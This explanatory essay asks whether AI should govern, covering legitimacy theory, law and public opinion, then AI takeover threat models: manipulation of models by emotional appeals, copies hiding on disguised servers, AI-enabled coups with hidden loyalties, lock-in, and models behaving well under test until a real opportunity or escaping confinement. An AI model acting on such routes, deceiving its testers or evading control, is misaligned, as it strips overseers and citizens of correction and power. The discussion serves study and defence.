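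The people who make or maintain an AI can also change it without anyone outside noticing. A developer can retrain a model, and an administrator can edit its instructions in a minute, whereas no one can change a human minister's convictions overnight. An auditor can partly guard against this by computing a short digital fingerprint of the model's files and instructions after testing them, then checking later that the version in use still matches. This would reveal a change made after the test, but not a bias trained into the model beforehand.

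An AI is harder to bribe or threaten than a human official because it has no bank account and no family. Edi Rama was right about that when he said that Diella has no cousins. But appeals to family can still sway an AI, which may have learned from human writing how people treat their relatives. Telling GPT-4o mini that it felt like family raised its compliance from 2 to 47 percent.

An AI's other great advantage is that people can record and repair it. An investigator can keep every message the system received, replay the conversation that went wrong, change one sentence and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a minister, who may not know why he agreed to something and has reasons to lie if he does. Once engineers find a fix, they can install it in all 100 districts on the same day, though KataGo's history shows that it may cover only the version of the trick they have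 seen. The logs are useful only if someone independent of the system's operators can read them.

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI rulers are easier or harder to manipulate than human ones. No human shopkeeper faced the same Anthropic employees with the same instructions, and Meincke and colleagues did not try their messages on people. At Binance, the attackers fooled at least two human engineers, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether they fooled the AI tool. Go does allow a direct comparison, and humans do better there, since an amateur can beat the program that beats KataGo.

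A fair test would give government officials and AI systems the same case files, containing lies, and count how often each approved a false claim. The result might depend on whether the liars could practise first. A careful AI that checked every record could well beat a tired official if the liars had only one attempt, but the official might be the safer choice if they had a month to practise on a copy of the AI.

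## Would an AI that governs well have a right to govern?

If an AI beat officials in a test like that, its advice would deserve consideration. Whether it should also make the final decisions is a question of legitimacy, which philosophers have asked about human experts since ancient Greece.

### The case for rule by the competent

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. Its owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is a little deaf, sees badly and knows little about sailing. The sailors all want to steer, although none has learned how, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thought that the people, like the owner, give control to whoever is best at winning them over.

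Rule by those who know best is called "epistocracy", a term that David Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) traces to the Greek word for knowledge. Epistocracy's best-known defender, Jason Brennan, starts from the rights of the governed rather than anyone's right to rule. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant out of prejudice. Most people would agree that the state should not enforce that verdict. Voters also impose high-stakes decisions on people who cannot refuse them, so Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent voters, just as defendants have a right to competent jurors. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his work, one of his books argues only that uninformed and irrational voters should choose not to vote, while an article argues that the law should bar them from voting.

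One of Brennan's proposals is already close to an algorithm. Everyone votes and takes a short quiz on political facts. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same mix of ages, incomes and so on would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the government follows that estimate.

Bartlett (2016) applies the argument to machines in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*. People can hold only about five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, yet governments must deal with the interests of nearly 200 countries. People also identify with groups, enjoy conflict and learn little from one another's mistakes. When a driver dies after failing to look out for a car coming the wrong way, hardly any other driver learns from it, whereas a network of self-driving cars could correct every car at once.

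Some of Bartlett's evidence is worthless. He lists IQ scores for twelve American presidents, from 91 for George W. Bush to 182 for Bill Clinton, but these came from an internet hoax, and the institute that supposedly calculated them does not exist. He also expects machines to be free of human group feeling, but appeals to family can sway machines too.

The argument does not depend on the IQ scores. Suppose a human benefits office wrongly refuses 5 percent of valid claims and an AI would refuse 2 percent. For every million valid claims, keeping humans in charge would deny 30,000 more people money they are legally owed. Anyone who prefers the human office has to explain to those people why having humans decide matters more than their income.

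### What makes an expert the boss?

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the traditional argument in three steps: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two steps, but Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and attacks the third. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls it the expert/boss fallacy.

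A doctor usually knows far more about an illness than the patient does, but gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from something else. Estlund argues that it cannot come from expertise unless people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. Those views need not all be right, but the views of people who are crazy or vicious don't count. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he tests the idea on religion. If knowing best gave a right to rule, whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true. Few non-Catholics would accept that, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics.

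The worry that experts have hidden biases also applies to AI. When Caplan compared economists' opinions with the public's, he controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replied that a reasonable person could still suspect that some other trait, which nobody had thought to check, skewed the views of educated people. A citizen could likewise suspect that an AI's training data had skewed its views in a way nobody had thought to check. Developers can test for the biases they know about, but a citizen can reasonably doubt the AI without proving that others exist.

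In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan has a point, since reasonable people can object to majority rule too. Estlund replies, in a passage quoted by Landa and Pevnick (2019), that a majority does rule over a minority, but epistocracy adds a comparison between people. Its laws rank some citizens' judgement below others', whereas in a democracy even an outvoted citizen's judgement counts equally.

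Estlund thinks that competence still matters. Flipping a coin would be as fair as an election and much cheaper, but hardly anyone would feel bound by laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. A method of government therefore has to do better than chance and be the best of those that people could generally accept. An AI could easily meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

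Brennan answers the charge of fallacy by saying that he wants to stop incompetent people from being the boss, not to make experts the boss because they are experts. That aim needs a weaker premise. His answer may rescue epistocracy among humans, where somebody is left to vote after the incompetent are excluded. But it cannot justify putting a machine in office, because an argument for taking power away from some people does not establish who should get it.

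Landa and Pevnick offer a way to have able rulers without committing the fallacy. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of epistocracy. The Swedish test scores fit this, since voters there choose politicians who are somewhat abler than average. But those politicians' authority comes from the election, and an equally able candidate who lost has none. Similarly, a parliament could give an AI a job because the AI was good at it, and the AI's authority would come from the parliament.

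### Guardians and kind masters

The political scientist Robert Dahl made a different case against expert rulers, whom he called guardians, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that they would need moral understanding, the virtue to act on it and technical knowledge, and that no identifiable group has ever shown that it has all three to the necessary degree. Technical knowledge also cannot settle questions about values and risk.

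Suppose a city can build one of two flood barriers. With the first, 100 people will certainly drown over the next century. With the second, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will drown and a 1 percent chance that 5,000 will. The second has the lower expected number of deaths, 50, but a city might reasonably refuse to risk a catastrophe. An engineer can supply these figures but may know no better than anyone else how much risk the city should take. Similarly, Plato's navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers have at least as good a claim as he does to choose which one.

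Dahl's doubts about guardians' knowledge apply fully to an AI that governs no better than capable officials. They might not apply to a superintelligence, which could know things no human guardian has known. His doubts about virtue would still apply, because a superintelligence could know what is good for people without wanting it for them.

Philip Pettit's objection would hold even if the ruler had both. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's life at will. A slave with a kind master may never receive a cruel order, but he has to stay on good terms with the master, who could change his mind at any time. Citizens avoid this position only if they can effectively contest and control what their rulers do. On Pettit's view, an AI tax office that treated everyone fairly but allowed no appeal would still dominate people.

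Being able to appeal an AI's decision to a human judge who can reverse it gives citizens some control over the AI, however capable it is. It matters just as much who can alter the system. If one company can retrain the AI whenever it likes, citizens depend on that company's goodwill, even if the AI has no will of its own.

Econlib, an economics commentary site, reaches a similar conclusion despite a much less favorable view of democracy. It grants that a bot might control a budget better than governments do and that a single voter has no real influence over the state. But when democracy works, a large majority can remove rulers who harm it, and a governing bot could hardly offer that. This objection is strongest against a bot that nobody can remove, and weaker against an AI whose mandate expires every four years, which would be easier to remove than many civil servants.

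### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's "service conception" is the account of authority most favorable to rule by AI. It holds that an authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. An authority is legitimate for a person if that person would follow those reasons better by accepting its directives as binding than by deciding alone. The directive then replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more consideration to it.

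A traffic signal shows how little intelligence it can take to coordinate people. Two drivers approach a crossroads, and each wants to get through quickly without a crash. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to go or wait, a quarter of the time both go and may collide, and another quarter of the time both wait and are delayed needlessly. Only one goes in the remaining half. If a signal instead picks one driver at random to go first, and both obey it, they avoid both problems every time. The signal has no information that the drivers lack. It helps because each driver can expect the other to follow it, so its authority rests partly on people already treating it as binding.

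A coin toss is good enough here because it matters much more that the drivers get a single answer than which answer they get. Lawmaking is rarely like that, which is why Estlund's coin fails. Many jobs fall between the two and take some skill, such as dispatching ambulances. An ordinary AI could do this better than crews choosing their own calls, since it would know where all the ambulances are. The crews would then have good reason to go where it sent them.

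Raz's conditions keep this kind of authority narrow:

- The directives have to serve reasons that the people concerned already have. A signal that delayed drivers so that they would look at advertisements would fail.
- Authority varies with the person and the subject. A government agency may have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but perhaps not over an expert pharmacologist.
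- Some matters are ones where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Even a program that picked better spouses than people do would have no right to arrange marriages.
- People need good grounds to believe that the authority does better than they would. For ambulances, response times and survival rates can provide them.

An authority does not lose its standing every time it makes a mistake, because people would gain little from the authority if they had to check each directive before following it. Raz makes an exception for errors so clear that no checking is needed. For example, a driver who has waited twenty minutes at a red light at an empty junction can conclude that the light is broken.

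Stephen Darwall objects that passing Raz's test still doesn't give anyone standing to issue orders. A woman might do much better in retirement if she obeyed a brilliant financial adviser than if she managed her own savings. She would be foolish to ignore him, but she would not wrong him by doing so, and he could not demand that she comply. This is Estlund's point again, and it seems right about advice that concerns one person. It is less convincing about the crossroads, where a driver who ignores the signal endangers others who rely on it. Raz's account therefore gives much more support to an AI that coordinates people for purposes they share than to one that chooses the purposes.

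### Permission that people can check

Seth Lazar applies similar ideas to the automated systems that already exercise power over people. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he asks three questions about any such power: what someone uses it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Good results settle only the first question. The second concerns procedure, such as treating like cases alike and hearing appeals. On the third, he holds that the right to govern comes from the people subject to the power, through democratic authorisation.

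Lazar judges that power exercised through AI has so far fallen well short on procedure, and that the companies behind it often lack proper authority. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies wanted phone apps to warn people who had been near an infected person. Apple and Google allowed only a design that protected privacy by keeping contacts out of a central database, which also made the apps less useful to human contact tracers. Lazar objects that two companies made this choice for everyone when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, though the choice itself may have been right. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) makes the same criticism of Facebook's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists because Facebook chose to create it.

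People also have to be able to find out whether a power passes these tests. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, calls this the publicity requirement. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The passer-by has no way to tell the constable from an impostor, so Lazar concludes that the town has given its constables no authority.

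Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when the public does not know which rule a system applies. The scheme averaged people's yearly income across every fortnight and sent them notices to repay benefits on that basis. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income. The scheme had no lawful basis for calculating debts this way. The calculation is simple arithmetic, so the problem was not that the system was too complex for people to understand.

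Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a trivial change to the input would have changed the result, and who authorised whom to use it. They do not need to understand the neural network. He thinks existing technology can provide such explanations if companies and governments stop using secrecy and complexity to avoid giving them. This standard also answers the objection that human minds are opaque too, because anyone can read a judge's reasons and check the evidence, even though she may not know her own deepest motives.

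A harder objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can measure whether a drug works, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. Those conditions are often missing in government. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts a new offence, nobody can learn whether that defendant would have committed it. Lazar's reply would allow less explanation in jobs like ambulance dispatch, where results are easy to measure.

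In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), legal scholar Gilad Abiri adds that an AI does not belong to the community it judges. Abiri considers the written principles, or "constitution", that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Publishing them helps people see what the system is for, but a private company wrote them, and individual decisions are still hard to explain. Abiri proposes that citizens use hearings and assemblies to draft the principles for AI systems in their own country. Involving citizens would answer the "who" question better than any improvement in the model could.

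### Rulers whose minds are like ours

Most of these objections apply whatever the ruler's ability. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (April 2026) asks what changes when the ruler is a superintelligence. Rost considers a fairly favourable case, in which a single superintelligent system tries to do its job and a constitution limits that job to a defined subject, such as checking compliance with treaties. Elected governments keep all other powers and may dissolve the system, which needs them to renew its mandate regularly.

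Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions and treats failure on any one as enough to reject it. Four of the failures are structural, meaning that no way of building the system would remove them. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to an AI no better at governing than capable officials.

| Condition | Superintelligence, according to Rost | AI of ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|
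| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory | Possible, if its designers make the reasons readable |
| Accountability: it must answer to someone who can impose consequences | Failure that better technology might fix | People can check its work, but a human has to answer for it |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed | Easier, unless too much has come to depend on it |
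| Non-domination: citizens can contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new political theory | Depends on appeals and on who controls the system |
| Subsidiarity: it decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better institutions might fix | Ability gives less reason to expand its job, but low cost might |
| Resilience: government survives if it fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix | The same danger if one model serves every office |

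Rost's worry about legitimacy depends on the distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to see it, which engineers might be able to fix. It is incomprehensible if people could see every step and still not follow it. John Rawls and many other philosophers hold that a government must justify its power with reasons that reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens cannot accept or reject reasons they cannot understand. A superintelligence could limit itself to reasoning that people understand, but it might then lose the advantage that made it worth appointing.

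Non-domination fails for a related reason. People can reform an ordinary institution that dominates them by giving courts more power or replacing the officials. These reforms don't remove the cause if the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people it governs. Parliaments could also consent to loosen the limits on the system's job, sensibly giving it one more subject each time it did well, until the elected governments had little left to decide.

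Rost concludes that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. When they do, one check can work even if another is weak. A central bank's discussions may be hard to follow, for example, but legislators can question its governors about inflation and eventually replace them. Under a superintelligence, every check depends on the same people understanding what the superintelligence does, so the checks can fail together. If three checks each miss 10 percent of abuses, one abuse in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same abuses.

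Rost admits that conditions drawn from democratic theory might seem certain to rule out a superintelligence, but replies that they produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but it would not persuade someone like Brennan, who judges a government mainly by its results. Rost's better answer to such a critic is that judging by results requires a measure the ruler does not control, and a superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether the measure was any good.

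An AI of ordinary ability avoids much of this, because officials as capable as the system can check its decisions. Suppose it decides a million benefit claims a year and an official needs ten minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take about 100 full-time staff, which might cancel the savings, but one person could review a random 1 percent. That would give a good estimate of the system's error rate, and appeals could catch some of the mistakes outside the sample.

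An AI with only ordinary ability could still have a mind unlike a person's, though, with blind spots like KataGo's. It could also be closed to inspection. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. In one study, it did no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information, yet defendants could not examine it because its developer claimed a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing, with warnings about its limits, as long as it did not determine the sentence.

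### What the law reserves for people

The Wisconsin court treated authority as something the law confers. Even a judge with a poor record can pass sentence, and a cleverer law professor cannot, because only the judge has been appointed. Most appointments to public office require a human being, even where the law never mentions AI. Wyoming, for example, requires a mayor to be a qualified voter.

Recent laws are more explicit. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies to recognise an AI as a legal person, and Idaho had passed a similar one in 2022. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or serving as a company's director or officer. Under such a rule, Kazakhstan's SKAI could not hold its board seat. These measures limit an AI's formal status more than its influence on decisions. A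 human director could still vote exactly as an AI advised, and a system can direct people without being a legal person, as a traffic signal does.

European law focuses more on the decision itself. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law authorises, and all require safeguards. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally decides.

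Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including some that assess benefit claims or help judges, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. These duties do not yet apply, and they will not help much if overseers end up signing documents they cannot understand.

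Since 2017, Germany's administrative procedure law has let authorities fully automate a decision if a legal provision allows it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. A program may calculate a fee from a fixed table, but this rule does not let it decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. A more capable program would gain no more authority under this rule, which depends on whether the decision requires discretion and whether lawmakers have allowed it to be automated.

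*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises both European and American regulation for avoiding the question of who authorised such systems to govern. The criticism seems fair for rules that only require a human overseer. An overseer can correct a bad decision, but having one does not show that the public agreed to let the system make it. Germany's rule does better, since lawmakers have to allow automation before an office can use it.

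### Would people accept it?

Public opinion is less settled than the law. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey, 51 percent favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of British respondents and 60 percent of Americans were opposed.

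The jump between the two surveys is probably due largely to the question asked. The later survey offered people a way to get rid of politicians, which may have been the main appeal for some. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what people think now that more than a billion of them use AI.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people's acceptance of AI decisions depends on more than how well the AI performs. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities explain them in terms they understand. Abiri expects people to accept AI decisions more readily if the rules come from institutions they already recognise and they can get an impartial review. Social media, for example, gave billions of people an easy way to speak and be heard, yet many of them still came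 to question why a few companies should set the rules.

Even overwhelming support in a survey would not authorise an AI to govern. Respondents do not say what the system may decide, who may change it or when its mandate ends, and they cannot withdraw their answers later. A law could set all these terms, and a later parliament could repeal it.

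## Could AI no cleverer than people take power and keep it?

A parliament can repeal an AI's mandate only while it can still enforce the repeal. People might lose that ability even if AI systems are no more intelligent than the officials they replace, though many writers on AI risk expect the loss to happen because AI systems will become far more intelligent than people.

### One system far ahead of the rest

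The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for takeover by superior intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself or design its successors, and each improvement speeds up the next.
2. The project that gets there first pulls so far ahead that no rival can catch up.
3. Its lead becomes a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it has enough technology and other resources to dominate the world completely.
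4. It uses this advantage to suppress its competitors and becomes a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

The second step depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable. Slow progress would probably leave several strong competitors, so a single ruler might not emerge.

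The last step is also open to doubt, because a party with a huge advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not impose a world government. Bostrom thinks an AI would be less restrained. A state's leaders disagree with one another, have scruples and are unsure whether an attack would work, while a superintelligence with a single goal might have none of these restraints.

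If the AI reliably obeyed its makers, they would rule the world through it; otherwise, the AI itself would rule. Either way, the argument depends on the system being far more capable than any human, because its whole advantage comes from being ahead.

### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people, because people could run so many AI systems. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes only that each system can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do.

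Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work at a human's pace. Each copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year, so the computing that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, based on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

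The result depends heavily on how much computing the first human-level AI takes to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each. If each copy needs as much computing to run as assumed above, that many operations would run only about 30,000 copies for a year, about as many as the staff of a large ministry. AI companies own much more computing than one training run uses, so they could run far more copies. But the number of copies would then depend on how many chips people build and what they use them for, both of which a government can see and regulate.

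Karnofsky also asks the reader to assume that the AIs work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later essays. He claims that they would win if they tried. He answers the obvious objection, that people could switch off the servers, by arguing that the AIs would first find somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent property for them, make a deal with a government, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work.

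Another objection is that different companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep any one group in check. Barak and Edelman's view that people with AI staff can compete with an AI in charge supports this objection. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if all these AIs sided with one another. So the disagreement is mostly about whose side the AIs would be on.

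No group has ever ruled simply because it was the largest, as Hume pointed out. A large population of AIs would have to organise before it could act together. Copies of one model might find this easier than people do, because they have the same aims and can predict one another.

Their similarity would also help the defenders. A developer could put one copy in 10,000 staged situations where a revolt seemed likely to succeed, and if it joined even once, the developer would have reason to suspect all the other copies. No government can do this with its soldiers. However, the AI may recognise the test and behave well until a real opportunity comes.

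### A ruler who needs no soldiers

An AI that does not seek power could still help a person take it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. They formally commanded the KGB's elite Alpha unit, but they needed its members' agreement to storm the Russian parliament building. The members refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists describe this dependence mathematically in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who could have a say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs. A supporter who helps a challenger take power cannot be sure of a place in the challenger's coalition, because the challenger can choose other people from the selectorate.

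In a very simple version, the leader has an amount *R* to spend, the coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*. A challenger can offer each member of a new coalition at most *R/W*, and a defector has a *W/S* chance of being in it. Defecting is therefore worth

$$\frac{W}{S}\times\frac{R}{W}=\frac{R}{S}$$

The leader has to pay each supporter slightly more than that supporter could expect from backing a challenger. With a budget of $1 billion, a selectorate of 100,000 and a coalition of 1,000, this comes to about $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. If machines replace 900 of the supporters, the bill falls to $1 million. The loss of 900 people who could refuse an order matters more than the money saved.

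Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could make such replacement possible. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. They identify three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use, and a few people could get exclusive access to AI that helps them seize power.

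Forethought, a research group, says its report focuses on AI better than the top human experts at things like weapons development, strategy and cyber offence. Plotters who rely on exclusive access to AI seem to need systems that good, since a weaker one would give them little advantage over everyone else. But replacing supporters doesn't require such capable AI, because a machine that takes over from a soldier at a checkpoint only needs to be about as good as the soldier. A president who refuses to leave office after losing an election already commands the army, so he needs obedience more than brilliant strategy.

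In such a coup a human rules at first, but a reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that this could change quickly. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him and cannot easily use people to control it, so a system with aims of its own would have an unusually good opportunity to take power itself. A dictator with an automated army would also depend on whoever maintained it. An engineer could depose him, much as Tiberius nearly lost his throne to the commander of his guard.

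Automation could also make coups harder. In 1991, the outcome depended on how a few officers felt about their orders. If a government trained its military systems to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, every unit would refuse at once. Whether automation helps or hinders a coup therefore depends on who trains the systems and who can check them. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties, giving several groups access to frontier systems, and having governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A plotter who corrupted one supplier's model would then still face the others.

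### Office by office

Unlike a coup, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone wanting power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People influence both by voting and shopping, but also because they could stop cooperating, and that threat weakens with every job AI takes over.

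AI could gain power without anyone intending it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't, and a government that taxes AI heavily may lose the industry to a neighbouring country. Companies that profit from AI can then lobby for laws that favour it. The AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people in each job, and many jobs require nothing close to superintelligence.

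States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs productive, contented taxpayers less, and many political scientists have found that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. So people who lose their economic importance can keep their political power if they have strong institutions beforehand.

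Pensioners are harder for Kulveit and colleagues' theory to explain. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet democratic governments treat them rather well because they vote. A defender of the theory could answer that the state depends on workers and soldiers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet seen whether people keep the right to vote when AI does almost all the work of enforcing it.

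It is unclear who would rule at the end of this process. Each system would make binding decisions in its own office, but perhaps no AI or person would direct them all. Anyone who wanted to reverse course would then have no ruler to overthrow and would have to undo thousands of arrangements, each of which had seemed sensible when it was made.

### Rule without heirs

Human rulers and their systems of government rarely last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove most of the reasons why. They don't explain how an institution would win power. They suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create one and give it the means to defend itself. It could then stay in power as follows:

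1. The founders store their goal in AI minds as well as in a written text. A text leaves people arguing about what its writers would have thought of a new technology, but the founders can discuss difficult cases with an AI in advance and then ask it to judge new ones.
2. The institution keeps many copies of these minds in different places and uses error correction to repair damaged data.
3. When an important question comes up, it starts a fresh copy of the original AI, whose goals have had no time to change. It also tests and resets the systems that do everyday work.
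4. The AIs don't age or die, so no successor with different views takes over.
5. AIs also do the work of soldiers, officials and power-station operators, so nobody can bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate.
6. The institution watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or a weapon that could destroy it.

The error correction in the second step is the most secure part. Suppose each stored copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 0.03 percent. With five copies, it is about 0.001 percent. The risk keeps falling exponentially as the number of copies grows, provided the errors are independent.

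Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares such an AI to the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton having the final word on the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. The institution's founders would keep setting its aims after their deaths, while the AI decided the cases. The people living under it would be ruled by an AI they could not remove. But the founders could choose to lock in very little. The institution could protect elections and basic rights and leave everything else to the voters, who could even keep the power to change the institution itself.

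Finnveden and colleagues assume AI of roughly human level, because superintelligence does not seem important to their argument. Their version of human level is demanding, since the AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which means matching both the best general and the best judge. They suspect that AI weaker than people in some areas might be enough, but they don't argue for this in detail.

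Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less confident that people could give AI the right goal and keep it from drifting. A majority vote among copies of an AI protects against random errors, but not against a persuasive argument that changes every copy's goals in the same way. Resetting an AI also makes it forget any recent trick played on it, so the trickster can try again. The institution could keep records of past attacks and have other systems watch for them. It could also refuse to consider troubling arguments or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make it quite easy to avoid changes in values, and they are especially confident that a stagnant civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years.

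Watching everyone would also be expensive at first. In 2022, chips with about as much computing power as a human brain cost around $10 an hour to rent. Using that much computing power to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, which is within the range Finnveden and colleagues give for a past decade, the cost would be $7 trillion a year. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution mainly has to control weapons and stop people from escaping into space.

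Being immortal may help an AI keep power less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, since a regime can survive its dictator and still change course. But if most dictators lose power for reasons other than age, an AI institution would gain more from having no human supporters who could turn against it than from being immortal.

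The argument is weakest when someone else has better AI. A human-level system may not understand what a more capable one is planning, so the institution might have to ban all AI more capable than its own. The institution also has to be dominant from the start. One reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values, and suggested that natural selection would take over. In that case, immortality and perfect copying would not guarantee that any one of them survived.

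### Power that people grant

These routes all rely on something other than individual brilliance, and sceptics of AI takeover also argue that power has other sources. In AI Impacts' counterarguments to the standard case for catastrophic risk, Katja Grace argues that humans dominate other animals because they share knowledge, tools and institutions, not because of their individual intellect. A person alone in a forest, without tools or anything learned from other people, is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee. An AI slightly cleverer than a person would therefore not acquire humanity's power. Its power would depend on its place in society, which people could refuse it or take away.

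Grace's argument counts strongly against the idea that an AI takes over once it passes some level of intelligence. It is less reassuring about AI of ordinary ability, because the people who grant it power need not be the people over whom it gets power. In 1521, Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox also helped him. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs and did not need the Aztecs to grant them power, because enough other people did.

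In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, and so propose letting AI become more capable while restricting what it can do in the world. They would do this using established methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so dangerous behaviour would probably show up early.

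One reply is that a sufficiently capable system could acquire power that nobody granted it. It might find a flaw in the software that confines it, or persuade a guard to let it out. The restrictions would then be limited by the skill of the people who designed them.

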